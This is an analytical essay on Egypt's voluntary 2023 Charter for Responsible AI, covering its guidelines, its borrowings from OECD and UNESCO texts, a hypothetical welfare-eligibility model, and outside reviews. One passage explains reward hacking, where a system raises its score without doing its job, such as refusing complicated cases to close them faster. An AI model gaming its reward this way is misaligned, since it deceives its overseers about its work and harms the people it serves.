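# The Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI (2023): principles, legal force and reception

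## What the Charter is and what it asks for

The *Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI* (2023) is a five-page set of guidelines for people and organisations that develop, deploy, manage or use artificial intelligence (AI) in Egypt. The National Council for Artificial Intelligence (the Council), a government body that the communications minister chairs, adopted it in April 2023. The Charter contains 29 guidelines under five principles: human-centredness, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, and security and safety. Compliance is voluntary. Lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning published norms for conduct that carry no legal penalty of their own.

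Soft law can still change behaviour, especially if it specifies who has to do what and makes somebody responsible for checking. How far the Council did this depends mostly on the Charter's wording.

### Origins and purposes

Egypt's Cabinet approved the creation of the National Council for Artificial Intelligence on 21 November 2019 and gave it the job of drawing up a national AI strategy and overseeing its implementation, according to Egypt Today's *Cabinet approves establishing national artificial intelligence council* (2019). The first strategy came out in 2021. In January 2026 the Cabinet widened the Council's remit to include quantum computing and other emerging technologies and changed its name to match, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cabinet expanded National Council for Artificial Intelligence mandate to include quantum computing*.

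The Charter was already planned at that point, under its present name. In the *Egypt National AI Strategy* (2021), the Council undertook to write guidelines as a reference "for AI practitioners and companies in Egypt" and listed work on legislation as a separate task. The strategy also has separate performance indicators for the publication of guidelines and for "a set of rules and regulations for responsible AI use". The Council therefore seems never to have intended the Charter to function as a law.

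The Council adopted the Charter on 19 April 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Egyptian Charter for Responsible Artificial Intelligence, including design requirements*, and launched it at its seventh meeting, chaired by the communications minister, Amr Talaat. Egypt had already joined the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In its introduction to the Charter, the Council explains that Egypt still needed a national text because most international recommendations were non-binding and "quite generic", and each country had to work out its own version. The drafters numbered the Charter version 1.0 and expected to review it every year.

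The National Council for AI gave the Charter two purposes. The first was a "soft launch" that would encourage citizens to "expect and demand the best" from AI and get everyone else involved with the technology to consider ethics in their plans. The second was to signal that Egypt was ready to follow responsible practice, which the Council wrote is something investors and the bodies that rank countries for AI readiness look for. Foreign developers could also learn from the Charter what Egypt needs.

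The launch statement, published as Egypt Innovate's *Egypt launches responsible AI charter*, weakens the first purpose by having citizens "learn about the governance frameworks" instead of "demand" anything. Egyptian officials gave much the same version to the OECD (2024) for its review of the country's AI policy, with greater awareness as the aim. The difference matters because citizens need an institution to take demands to, which they don't need in order to learn about a framework. The second purpose can largely be met without enforcement. A careful investor might ask whether anybody follows the guidelines, but a country can earn some credit in a readiness ranking simply by publishing them.

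No sanction backs any of the Charter's 29 guidelines, although ten of them contain the word "must". That wording invites some descriptions that make the Charter sound firmer than it is. Digital Policy Alert's summary says the Charter "mandates" that AI systems harm nobody, and Farahat (2026), in *Towards responsible use of artificial intelligence in science and research*, calls it an "ethical and regulatory framework". The legal guide *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), from Chambers, notes that the Council had issued no official regulations specific to AI, which left the field to ethical guidelines and existing laws. At a meeting after the launch, the Council was still discussing whether Egypt needed an AI law, according to Daily News Egypt's *National Council for Artificial Intelligence reviews second phase of National AI Strategy*.

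### Five principles, 29 guidelines

The Council split the guidelines into two lists. The 13 general guidelines are for everybody who makes, uses or feels the effects of AI, and the 16 implementation guidelines are technical and procedural rules, mainly for organisations that develop, deploy or manage AI systems. (General 4 below means the fourth guideline on the first list, Implementation 14 the fourteenth on the second.) At the end of each guideline the drafters put a tag in brackets with the one principle they thought most relevant to it. Counting the tags gives this distribution:

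| Principle | Guidelines | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 10 | General 7, 8, 10; Implementation 2, 4, 5, 10, 14, 15, 16 |
| Fairness | 7 | General 3, 4, 5; Implementation 6, 9, 12, 13 |
| Security and safety | 5 | General 11; Implementation 1, 3, 7, 11 |
| Human-centredness | 4 | General 1, 6, 9, 13 |
| Transparency and explainability | 3 | General 2, 12; Implementation 8 |

On this count, accountability is the largest category, with ten guidelines and about a third of the text, but the count is misleading. Several of the ten give advice on running a software project well, such as starting with a pilot, hiring people who know the subject and building from open components. Another encourages organisations to share data with researchers. The right to challenge an AI system's decision, which many readers would look for under accountability, is classed under fairness. Consent to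 the use of personal data is under security and safety, because the Charter has no separate principle of privacy. Of the three transparency guidelines, one is about training courses and public awareness, and the other two cover what the people behind a particular system should disclose or explain.

The tags therefore index the text only roughly and reflect its priorities poorly. Sorting the guidelines by the people they address is more useful.

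### Who has to do what

The provisions most useful to ordinary people are on the general list. Under General 2, users have a "fundamental right" to know when they are dealing with an AI system rather than a human, as with an automated call centre. Under General 4, anyone adversely affected by a system should be able to challenge the outcome, based on plain information about the factors and logic behind it. General 3 is a broad rule against harm, with special care for children, people with disabilities and people with little money or schooling. General 5 calls for documented procedures to put things right after unauthorised use of an AI system.

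In General 6, the Council says that designers should not aim primarily to replace human labour, except where the work is dangerous. If a useful system will cost jobs anyway, its owner, whether state or private, should prepare for this with retraining, support for displaced workers and access to new jobs. This is one of the few items on the general list that make clear who is responsible for a duty.

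General 10 and 11 deal with control. A natural or legal person (a human being, or an organisation such as a company) must always be responsible for what a system does, and AI systems should not have legal personality. Under the heading "Final Human Determination", humans remain in charge of decisions and can modify, stop or retire a system. The system's owner must decide which individuals hold that power.

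The remaining general guidelines are closer to statements of policy. The well-being of citizens is the primary goal of AI in government (General 1), and existing Egyptian law applies at every stage of a system's life (General 7). Regulators in each field introduce certification or something similar (General 8), but this guideline is written in the present tense and specifies no regulator or date. Countries should keep working on international guidelines for military AI (General 9), though the Charter contains no rule for Egypt's own armed forces. General 12 promotes education about AI, and General 13 gives priority to systems that help start-ups and small firms.

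The Charter is much more specific about developers. A project should "ideally" begin with a pilot, with success criteria to meet before it is scaled up (Implementation 2). Systems that go into production must come from organisations with proven experience, and the team should include system architects, operations and quality assurance engineers, cybersecurity experts, software engineers, data scientists, AI engineers, a subject expert and a project manager (Implementation 4; Implementation 5 adds more on subject experts). This is sensible advice for a bank, but a start-up of four people could not easily follow it, and a new one has no record of finished products to show. Implementation 4 is therefore in tension with the aim in General 13 of putting start-ups first, and the Charter does not specify which takes priority.

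Developers must also manage risks systematically, covering privacy, digital security, safety and bias alongside the usual software process (Implementation 7). Their systems should stay safe under normal use, misuse and other adverse conditions (Implementation 1), with extra measures for "sensitive or mission-critical" applications, which the Council did not define (Implementation 3). The guideline on explainability is more usable than most because it gives developers a default. When in doubt, they should pick the simpler and more explainable model if it is good enough for the job. The degree of explanation varies with the application, and the project's sponsors must be clear that greater accuracy may make a system less explainable (Implementation 8).

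The Charter requires prior authorisation from the owner for any use of data outside the public domain. Personal data must also be anonymised or encrypted, and their use requires express written consent under the applicable laws (Implementation 11). Running systems require regular monitoring for data drift, the gradual change in incoming data that makes a model less reliable because it learned from older data (Implementation 12). The other guidelines in this group ask organisations to work with a representative sample of the people a system is for (Implementation 6), to consider its effects on language and culture (Implementation 9) and to open their data to researchers where privacy allows (Implementation 10).

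Implementation 13, the most sweeping guideline in the Charter, applies only to foreign companies. They must adhere to the Charter as a whole, train their models on local data relevant to the Egyptian market, test their products before launch, and respect "local customs and religious and social traditions and norms". No guideline gives Egyptian companies the same general instruction. The Council set no threshold for compliance and appointed nobody to judge it, so it is hard to know whether a foreign developer's general-purpose chatbot with some Egyptian text in its training data would qualify, or which customs it would have to respect.

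The last three implementation guidelines are for the state. Every government AI project must be preceded by a thorough impact assessment (Implementation 14). Projects should use components from a planned National AI Platform and, until that exists, open-source and "white box" technology, meaning tools whose workings others can inspect (Implementation 15). This follows the 2021 strategy, in which the National Council for Artificial Intelligence linked open tools to transparency and warned against dependence on a single supplier. The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (the Ministry) should commission and supervise government AI projects and report on them periodically to the Council (Implementation 16). These are the only guidelines in the Charter with a named supervisor, so it names none for an Egyptian company that uses AI to screen job applicants or price insurance.

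The Arabic version, *الميثاق المصري للذكاء الاصطناعي المسؤول* (2023), has the same 29 guidelines with the same tags, but some of the wording differs in substance. The Arabic text has the Ministry supervising government projects and omits the word "commissioned", but its Implementation 6 is stronger because it states that the teams themselves should include representatives of the people a system serves. Neither version contains a rule on which prevails.

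### A hypothetical case: a model for welfare payments

Suppose a social welfare ministry wants a model to decide who qualifies for a monthly cash payment. The case and its figures are invented.

The welfare ministry starts with the impact assessment in Implementation 14, which consists of seven questions.

1. What is the problem, and is AI the best way to solve it? Say that decisions take four months and that offices in different towns reach different results.
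2. Are the data ready, in sufficient volume and quality? The ministry has ten years of past decisions, but some offices kept them only on paper.
3. Is the underlying process sound? If the delay comes from lost documents, a faster decision at the end of the chain will not help, and the drafters warn that AI amplifies the faults of a broken process.
4. What is the financial impact, including indirect costs such as lost jobs? Here that means the price of the system and the future of the caseworkers.
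5. What is the social impact, if any? A wrong refusal can leave a family without money for food.
6. What is the environmental impact, if any? Probably small.
7. Are the data diverse enough to cover everyone the system will judge? Street vendors and day labourers leave few traces in payroll records, so a model could easily misread their incomes.

The ministry must then use the answers to compare the AI project with a solution that doesn't use AI. Here the obvious alternative is a published income threshold that clerks check against existing records, which would be cheaper and easier to explain. The AI project can be approved only if its benefits outweigh its costs.

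These are good questions, and an honest official could well drop the project after the third. But the Council did not say who assesses the project or who approves it. The most natural reading is that the welfare ministry assesses its own plan. The Council also gave no method for weighing faster decisions against wrongful refusals, and did not require anyone to publish the result.

Suppose the ministry then pilots the model on 10,000 old applications and requires 95 per cent agreement with the caseworkers. The model agrees in 9,600 cases and passes. Of the 400 disagreements, 300 are refusals of day labourers whom the caseworkers had accepted. The pilot still succeeds under Implementation 2, which is about technical viability. An official who took General 3's advice about biased data seriously would look at the 300 refusals and stop, but nobody is assigned to look at them or specifically required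 to approve the success criteria.

The Charter does name two bodies responsible for supervision. The Ministry supervises the project to ensure that it complies with the Charter, and reports to the Council. In the English version, the Ministry also commissions the project, which would give it leverage because it could refuse to accept the system. In the Arabic version, it only supervises, and has no express power to halt a project over the welfare ministry's objections. The communications minister heads the Ministry and chairs the Council, so the Ministry reports to a body led by its own minister, although other ministries and outside experts also sit on it.

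Once the model is in use, General 11 clearly requires the welfare ministry, as owner, to designate the people who can change the system or switch it off. It is less clear whether a human must make each individual decision. The English version could mean only that some official must be able to switch the system off. The Arabic version opens with a sentence to the effect that the final decision is always a human one, which fits better with having a caseworker sign every refusal. On that reading, the model could recommend decisions but not make them, and the ministry would have to give up part of its original plan.

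Suppose the model now turns down a day labourer. He may struggle to find out that a model was involved, because the right to know in General 2 belongs to an "end-user using an AI system", and the user here was the clerk who took his papers. If he does find out, under General 4 he should be able to contest the refusal and get the reasons in plain language, which will be easier if the developers followed the advice in Implementation 8 and chose a simple model. The English version says that "appropriate mechanisms should be in place", while the Arabic says only that people should be allowed to object. Neither version names a body to handle his complaint, sets a deadline for an answer or requires a wrong refusal to be corrected. General 10 guarantees that some person or organisation is responsible for the outcome, but the Charter has no rule for deciding whether that is the welfare ministry,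 its contractor or the Ministry.

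## How the text compares with the OECD and UNESCO principles

The National Council for AI says it drew on guidelines from the OECD, UNESCO, the World Health Organization, the engineers' association IEEE and the European Union, as well as from countries such as Singapore and the UK. The Charter takes whole sentences from the OECD and UNESCO texts. By comparing it with those two texts, we can tell which gaps in the welfare case the Council inherited and which it introduced.

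### Two texts that bind nobody

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It has five principles for everyone involved with AI (1.1 to 1.5) and five recommendations to governments (2.1 to 2.5). It is not legally binding, but countries that adhere to it make a political commitment, and the OECD expects them to do their best to follow it. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed the principles by the time they were revised in May 2024. The Charter predates that revision, so it is fairer to compare it with the 2019 wording.

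Egypt is not an OECD member, but in March 2021 it became the first Arab or African country to adhere to the OECD Recommendation on AI. *Egypt partakes in drafting OECD Recommendations on AI*, by Alaa El-Din, reports that Egypt also translated the text into Arabic and that the Ministry took part in the drafting. In its history of the text, the OECD credits a group of more than 50 experts who met between September 2018 and February 2019, but it names no countries, so this account neither confirms nor rules out the Ministry's involvement.

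UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) is much longer, with four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas in more than 120 numbered paragraphs. UNESCO's General Conference adopted it on 23 November 2021 and recommended that member states apply it "on a voluntary basis". Egypt's part in the drafting is better documented here. Intelligent CIO reported that the Ministry hosted the online consultation of Arab states on the first draft and that Egypt was elected to an advisory working group. *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Strategies in Egypt* (2026), from the Egyptian free-expression group AFTE, states that Egypt ratified the Recommendation, but it is not a treaty and so is not subject to ratification.

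Egypt later took up UNESCO's offer of a readiness assessment, which looks at a country's laws, institutions and technical capacity. Officials, companies, academics and civil society groups joined the consultations, according to Daily News Egypt's *Egypt hosts AI Readiness Assessment Methodology consultation*. The Ministry and UNESCO launched the resulting report in September 2025 with EU funding, according to EU Neighbours South's *EU and Egypt Launch AI Readiness Report* (2025).

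The Charter is voluntary, like the OECD and UNESCO texts, so its added value depends on being more specific than they are. The Council's complaint that international texts are generic is fair for the OECD principles, whose 2019 version covered accountability in a single sentence. It is less fair for UNESCO's text, which is more specific than the Charter in several places.

### What the drafters copied

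The closest match is the right to challenge an outcome. General 4 and OECD Principle 1.3 share a run of 33 identical words, including an unnecessary comma after "factors". They differ only in the opening, where the OECD asks those who build and run AI to provide information that would enable a challenge, and the Charter asks for somewhat more, "appropriate mechanisms" to make one. The OECD put this right under transparency and the Council tagged it as fairness, but the label matters little, and the OECD's review of Egypt also discusses the right under fairness. In 2024 the OECD limited the plain-language information to cases "where feasible and useful", while the Charter still has the older, firmer wording.

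UNESCO had gone further than either. Under its paragraph 38, people should be told when an algorithm has informed a decision, whether or not they used the system themselves, and should be able to take their case to "a designated staff member" with the power to review and correct the decision. The day labourer in the welfare case had neither the notice nor the means of review. The Charter follows the more generic model, although this more specific one was available.

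Implementation 1 is the first sentence of OECD Principle 1.4, on robustness, with one addition and a small change in wording. The Charter adds "reward hacking", without defining it, to the OECD's list of conditions under which a system should stay safe. In some kinds of machine learning, developers steer a system with a numerical score, called a reward, and training strengthens whatever behaviour raises it. Reward hacking occurs when the system raises the score without doing the job. For example, a system rewarded for closing cases quickly might end up refusing the complicated ones. The term fits the list a little awkwardly, because the other items are circumstances of use and reward hacking is a fault in the training. The Charter also changes the OECD's "foreseeable use or misuse" to "foreseeable use, misuse", probably through an editing error. Read literally, the new wording would hold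 developers to account even for misuse that nobody could have foreseen.

The clause on displaced workers in General 6 comes from the OECD's recommendation 2.4, which is addressed to governments. The Egyptian Charter keeps the list of measures in the same order but moves the duty to the owner of the system, which makes the clause more demanding for companies. It also gives workers less say by omitting the phrase "including through social dialogue", which refers to talks between governments, employers and workers' representatives.

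Two other guidelines come from UNESCO almost unchanged. General 10, on legal personality, closely follows paragraph 68 of the Recommendation, including the sentence about human oversight and "a comprehensive approach". In the same paragraph, UNESCO asks states to introduce liability frameworks where necessary, or to clarify existing ones, so that it is clear who is accountable for what. The Council copied the principle but left out that request. As a result, the welfare case ends with three parties that could be responsible and no rule for deciding which one is.

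Implementation 9, on language and culture, repeats paragraph 95 of the UNESCO Recommendation almost word for word, but replaces "Member States" with "Developers of AI systems". The new subject fits the second half poorly, because designing strategies to keep dialects and endangered languages in use is work for a culture ministry rather than a firm that makes voice assistants.

General 6 and Implementation 9 make the same change of subject, turning a task for governments into one for whoever owns or builds a system. General 12 makes the whole "AI ecosystem" responsible for the public education about AI that UNESCO calls for. Implementation 10, however, adds to the state's duties. UNESCO wants states to encourage private companies to open their data to researchers, and the Charter extends this to government agencies. But UNESCO addressed its Recommendation primarily to states, and the Council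 reused its sentences with other subjects, so the Charter gives the Egyptian state fewer duties than the Recommendation does.

### The OECD's own mapping

In its 2024 review, the OECD went through the Charter principle by principle. It described the provisions without numbering them, so the guideline numbers below are inferred from its descriptions.

| OECD principle (2019) | What the OECD matched with it | Guidelines |
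|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Protection of the environment; impact assessment of government projects | General 1; Implementation 14 |
| 1.2 Human-centred values and fairness | Citizens' well-being, protection of workers, the right to challenge, less bias and harm, consent to data use, work with end-users, local customs | General 1, 3, 4, 6; Implementation 6, 11, 13 |
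| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | Disclosure that a user is dealing with AI, interpretable models, public understanding of AI | General 2, 12; Implementation 8 |
| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Final human determination, safety in adverse conditions, sensitive applications, risk management, data standards | General 11; Implementation 1, 3, 7, 11 |
| 1.5 Accountability | Existing Egyptian law, certification, human responsibility for outcomes | General 7, 8, 10 |

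On this reading, the OECD matched 18 of the 29 guidelines to its principles. Most of the other 11 are about running projects, such as pilots and the make-up of teams, so they understandably have no counterpart in a statement of values. The omission of Implementation 16 is more surprising, because supervision by the Ministry is the closest thing the Charter has to an enforcement mechanism, and one would expect to find it under accountability.

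The OECD found Charter provisions that fit each of its five principles, but it did not list the parts of those principles that have no match in the Charter, so a reader could easily think that the two texts have the same content.

### What Egypt added

The OECD names two provisions in the Charter that go beyond its own principles, one on working with end-users to develop AI products and the other on foreign systems respecting local customs. The Charter also goes further by requiring foreign companies to train their models on local data, and by including a seven-question impact assessment and supervision by the Ministry. These five provisions are among the most concrete in the Charter and are the best answer to the complaint that such texts are generic. They are not all purely Egyptian, since UNESCO has something comparable to the rule on customs and to two of the last three.

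Like the Charter, UNESCO asks public authorities to assess whether AI is appropriate before they adopt it (paragraph 57). The Charter puts this more plainly than either international text, with practical questions an official can answer, such as whether the data are ready or the underlying process is broken. But UNESCO wants the assessment procedure to include external review and, where appropriate, to be open to the public, and the Charter requires neither. UNESCO also says that a state should prohibit a use of AI that would violate its human rights obligations (paragraph 57), whereas the Charter allows a project to go ahead if its benefits outweigh its costs (Implementation 14). A system that saved a great deal of money while wrongly cutting off a small group of claimants could therefore pass the Charter's test and fail UNESCO's.

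Supervision involves a similar trade-off. UNESCO lists welfare, along with law enforcement and employment, among the uses that are sensitive for human rights, and asks states to have oversight authorities, including independent data protection authorities, monitor them (paragraph 62). The Council named a specific supervisor, which a global text cannot do. It chose the ministry that already oversees the government's digital projects. That ministry has the expertise but isn't independent of the government whose systems it supervises.

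The rule on customs in Implementation 13 probably has a source too. In paragraph 65, UNESCO asks states to take account of "local customs and religious traditions" when they make AI policy. Four shared words are much weaker evidence than 33, and the drafters could have arrived at the phrase on their own. If they did borrow it, they left out the rest of the sentence, in which human rights take precedence over custom. If a foreign developer's Egyptian customers want a chatbot to refuse certain religious or political questions, the Charter only instructs the developer to follow the norms, whereas UNESCO's text puts human rights first.

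### What the drafters left out

OECD Principle 1.2 begins with respect for "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". The Charter uses none of these three terms, nor the words "dignity", "freedom" or "discrimination". It does cover some of the substance under other names, including privacy, consent, protection for vulnerable groups and the right to challenge a decision.

General 12 of the Charter leaves out the human rights element of UNESCO's paragraph 103, which calls for awareness programmes on the opportunities and challenges of AI and on its impact on human rights, "including children's rights". The Council's version keeps the opportunities and challenges but replaces human rights with a list of types of machine learning. The Charter is short and the Council wanted "actionable insights", so the drafters may have cut whatever sounded like a preamble, but brevity can't explain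 this edit because the replacement is no shorter. The drafters could also point to General 7, which makes every AI system subject to Egyptian law, and Egypt's constitution protects privacy. But people invoke human rights partly to judge a country's laws, and a rule that systems must obey those laws doesn't help with that.

Still, one cannot infer a motive from the wording, and the Egyptian government does not avoid the term "human rights" everywhere. Its later guidelines on generative AI include protecting human rights among their aims, according to the summary beside the Charter in the OECD's policy database.

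The missing traceability requirement is a smaller omission on paper but perhaps a more serious one in practice. Traceability means keeping records of the data, processes and decisions behind a system, so that someone can later establish how it reached a result. The OECD's 2019 Principle 1.4 has three paragraphs, on robustness, traceability and risk management. The Charter adapts the first as Implementation 1 and the third as Implementation 7, where it strengthens "should" to "must", but it has no counterpart to the second.

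In the welfare case, this means nobody has to record which version of the model refused the day labourer, or what data it used. His right to an explanation, and any attempt by the Ministry to find out why refusals cluster among people like him, then depend on whether the developers happened to keep the files. The "white box" tools in Implementation 15 would let an inspector see how the model works in general, but the inspector would still need a record of what it did in March. In 2024 the OECD moved traceability to its accountability principle, and an Egyptian traceability requirement would also be most useful under accountability.

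Finally, the Charter omits UNESCO's statement that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", and none of its guidelines mentions either practice. (Social scoring means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them accordingly.) In UNESCO's paragraph 26, that statement directly follows the sentence containing the phrase the Charter uses as the heading of General 11, "Final Human Determination". UNESCO applies the phrase to decisions that are hard to reverse or that may involve life and death. The Council strengthened the principle by extending it to all decisions. An Egyptian agency that wanted to use facial recognition on crowds would have to complete an impact assessment and accept the Ministry's supervision, but the Charter would not prohibit the system.

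It is hard to know how much difference the sentence would have made. Egypt belongs to the organisation that adopted it, but so do countries that carry out this kind of surveillance, as IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that week. A government can copy a prohibition and ignore it, or omit one and still avoid the practice. Matching wording is good evidence of the Charter's sources, but it does not show how anyone in Egypt uses AI.

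## What outside reviewers concluded

The OECD, a rights group, an AI company, a law firm and a lawyer who works with UNESCO have published judgements on the Charter. They worked from documents and, in the OECD's case, interviews, so their reviews can establish whether the text is clear enough to follow and whether the institutions it relies on exist. None of them checked whether the owners of AI systems in use in Egypt followed the guidelines, though some of the checks would be simple. A researcher could ring a dozen automated call centres and note which tell callers they are talking to a machine (General 2), or ask ministries for the impact assessments that should have preceded their AI projects (Implementation 14).

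### Guidance, monitoring and law

The most thorough review is the OECD's, published in May 2024. It was part of a three-year programme that Egypt and the OECD agreed on in 2021 to bring Egyptian policy closer to OECD standards. The analysts interviewed people online in 2022 and in Egypt that November. The interviewees they name include academics, staff of several technology firms, and officials from the ministries of justice, health and agriculture, but no one from a rights group, trade union or consumer body. The Ministry gave the analysts considerable help.

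The visit took place five months before the Council adopted the Charter, so the interviewees could not have described how it worked in practice. The OECD's conclusions about the Charter must therefore rest mostly on the text and on what Egyptian officials supplied. Officials did tell the analysts that the budget for the national AI strategy went mainly to the Ministry, and that there was no clear mandate on how other ministries should contribute to AI projects. This complicates Implementation 16, under which the Ministry is supposed to supervise those other ministries' projects.

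The OECD's assessment is favourable but modest. It calls the Charter the "primary document" expressing Egypt's commitment to the five values-based principles, and finds that Egypt is "taking steps towards implementing elements" of them. It also notes that the Charter does not define "sensitive or mission-critical" applications. On surveillance, the review describes facial recognition as a worry in many countries, then discusses the Charter's fairness provisions without mentioning that none of them covers it.

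The analysts were blunter about data protection. Egypt had passed a Personal Data Protection Law (No. 151 of 2020), but in 2024 the government had still not issued the executive regulations, the detailed rules needed to apply it fully. The OECD wrote that this created uncertainty about the Charter's implementation. The Charter relies on existing law for personal data (General 7 and Implementation 11), and if nobody can enforce that law, the reference to it adds little. The government issued the regulations in November 2025, so this criticism applies to the Charter's first two and a half years.

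In its three recommendations about the Charter, the OECD asked for more detailed guidance, including guidance for particular sectors, and gave Singapore's AI Verify as a model. AI Verify is a government toolkit that a company runs on its own computers to test a model and record its answers to a list of process checks. It then produces a report the company can show to others. With an Egyptian toolkit, the welfare ministry in the earlier example could, for instance, compare refusal rates between occupations, which would make the 300 rejected day labourers hard to miss.

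The OECD also advised Egypt to monitor the Charter's impact and to write its values into enforceable laws, regulations and standards. It called for a plan to involve universities, civil society and businesses.

Yacoub's *The new ‘Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI’* predicted problems with interpretation and enforcement a year before the OECD published its review. The article appeared in May 2023 on the website of Synapse Analytics, an AI company. Yacoub expected developers, deployers and users to interpret the Charter's loose wording differently. He or she also warned that Egypt tends to be slow to apply its technology laws after passing them, which the article attributes partly to over-centralised government.

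The article's warning about delay holds up well, given how long the data protection regulations took, but its account of the Charter is unreliable. It lists six principles, including "human rights and dignity" and international cooperation, when the Charter has five and neither of those is among them. Yacoub's main example of a loophole is about international cooperation, so it relies on a principle the Council did not adopt. Synapse also has a stake, since it is a company the guidelines address. The OECD interviewed one of its people, so the two assessments are not completely independent.

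Lawyers have had less trouble classifying the Charter. The Cairo firm Shehata & Partners, which wrote the Egyptian chapter of the Chambers guide, calls it "preliminary guidance" and expects AI legislation and executive regulations to fill the gaps. Morrison Foerster, an international law firm, lists it under "Principles, Studies, & Recommendations". A legal guide is a good source on the Charter's legal status because its readers need to know what they can be penalised for. The Shehata chapter is a weaker source for its claim that the Charter and the Council make Egypt "an emerging hub for AI innovation", because it offers the two initiatives themselves as the evidence.

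Farahat, the lawyer who was lead expert for UNESCO's readiness assessment of Egypt, has the most favourable view. He describes the Charter as a comprehensive framework and credits it with "strict human oversight" and protection of vulnerable groups from bias. But he also writes that Egypt needs a comprehensive governance framework for AI, a data protection framework and an ethical framework to prevent misuse, which seems inconsistent with his description of the Charter.

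Farahat comes closer to resolving this when he suggests that the Charter and individual universities' policies could be the foundations of an ethical framework for research. His main example is a policy Cairo University adopted in 2024, which requires researchers to disclose their use of AI tools and get informed consent from the people they study. Students generally may not submit AI-generated work unless they have revised it to reflect their own thinking. These rules apply to known people inside an institution that can check their work. The Charter has nothing comparable for companies, and Farahat's example makes a better case for what could be built on the Charter than for the Charter as it stands.

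Favourable and sceptical reviewers mostly agree about what is missing, but they differ over how much credit Egypt should get for making a start.

### Who was in the room

The Association for Freedom of Thought and Expression (AFTE) judges the Charter less favourably than the other reviewers do. Its July 2026 assessment is a desk review comparing Egypt's strategies and guidelines with OECD advice on AI in government and with the European Union's AI Act, a binding 2024 law that sorts uses of AI by risk. AFTE, which campaigns for free expression, chose the EU law as its main benchmark because of its legal force and its attention to rights. A voluntary five-page text was bound to fall short of that benchmark. Most of the paper is about the national AI strategies, especially the second edition of 2025, and AFTE's objections to those don't necessarily apply to the Charter.

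The complaint about consultation does apply to the Charter. AFTE found no information about which experts contribute to the Charter's reviews. It also found plenty of consultation with companies, technical specialists, public bodies and international partners in the activities of the government's AI centre, but none with parliament or civil society. This matters especially for a voluntary text, because people who help write rules are more likely to know them and to complain when someone ignores them.

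Civil society groups joined UNESCO's consultations after the Council had adopted the Charter, so their involvement can't show who had a say in drafting it. The OECD had already advised Egypt to involve civil society and consult citizens more widely on the AI strategy. However, the OECD's own list of interviewees included none of the people it wanted Egypt to consult, which slightly weakens its advice.

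AFTE states that the Council reviews the Charter every two years, which is wrong or at least differs from every other account. Version 1.0 provides for annual reviews, and the communications minister promised the same at the launch, according to Egypt Innovate. AFTE's footnote cites version 1.0, so a later version probably doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps AFTE took the interval from another of the Council's guidelines. On either timetable the first review was due by April 2025, and AFTE was still working from version 1.0 in July 2026.

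### Human oversight, jobs and the courts

AFTE welcomes the Charter's principle that humans have the final say, but fears that oversight could become "purely bureaucratic and formal". In the welfare example, suppose the model sends a caseworker 300 proposed refusals in a seven-hour day. She has 84 seconds for each, too little time to review the file. If she signs them all, a human has still made every decision, and the ministry has complied with even the stricter Arabic version of General 11. AFTE recommends that the government set out how officials and AI systems should share analysis and decision-making, so that real oversight can be distinguished from routine approval.

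AFTE reproduces a chart from Egypt's first AI strategy, which divides uses of AI into three groups: the system decides and acts alone, the system decides and people carry out the decision, or the system only makes recommendations. Traffic lights and self-driving vehicles are in the first group. Letting traffic lights change without human approval is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the Charter's rule that the final decision is always a human one. The Charter would be easier to follow if the Council had included the chart and used it to specify where human approval is necessary.

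AFTE also questions how the government can combine its preference for "white box" tools with its plans for generative AI and large language models. These models produce their output through billions of calculations that even their developers struggle to trace. The Charter's preference for simple models and white box tools (Implementation 8 and 15) raises the same problem. A ministry can publish a language model's code and weights and still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer. AFTE's request for separate rules on neural networks, alongside the existing guidelines on generative AI, is less convincing because today's generative models are themselves neural networks.

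AFTE and the OECD disagree about guideline General 6, which places duties on owners whose systems eliminate jobs. The OECD regards these duties as a measure for a fair transition. AFTE reads the guideline as permitting job losses that could widen inequality, and points to the second strategy's plans for automated tour guides and trip planning in a country with a large tourism workforce. Both are reasonable readings of the text. Which proves right depends on whether owners pay for the retraining, and the Charter gives dismissed workers no way to make them pay.

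The sharpest disagreement is about what the state should use AI for. AFTE objects to the second strategy's plans to use AI in the courts, including for legal assistance during trials and the "assessment of cases and claims", and to gauge public opinion. It regards the court plans as a threat to the right to a fair trial under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that binds Egypt. It fears that a tool for gauging opinion would be used for surveillance, because the state already tightly controls public debate.

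Farahat lists nearly the same projects as opportunities for research and development, but in milder terms. He writes "classification of court cases" where AFTE has an assessment of claims, and the difference is considerable. Sorting new cases into family, labour and commercial disputes saves a clerk some time, and mistakes are easy to correct. But if software rates the strength of a claim for a judge, it may influence the outcome without the losing party ever learning about it.

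The OECD reports that the judicial system already uses a speech transcription tool from a government innovation centre. This use is less worrying, as long as somebody keeps the recordings and checks the transcripts against them.

The Charter does not define "sensitive or mission-critical", so a court could decide for itself whether the extra safety measures apply to its software. The OECD noted the missing definition, which is also relevant to AFTE's alarm about the courts. AFTE wants the government to assign an expected level of risk to each application, which would solve the problem the OECD identified. Neither review provides evidence that an Egyptian court has let software assess a claim or that an agency has used AI to monitor opinion. AFTE relies on a list of intended uses, and governments often fail to carry out such plans.

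### What readiness assessments reward

Egyptian officials can also cite readiness assessments, which are more flattering. Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report* describes UNESCO's assessment, which the Ministry helped to produce, as intended to be both a diagnosis and a joint action plan. The assessment was not yet public at its launch, but its recommendations had already gone into the second AI strategy, which the Council released in January 2025. Working this closely with a government makes it more likely that somebody will act on the advice, but it is a poor way to judge how well the Ministry supervises AI projects, because the Ministry would be helping to assess itself.

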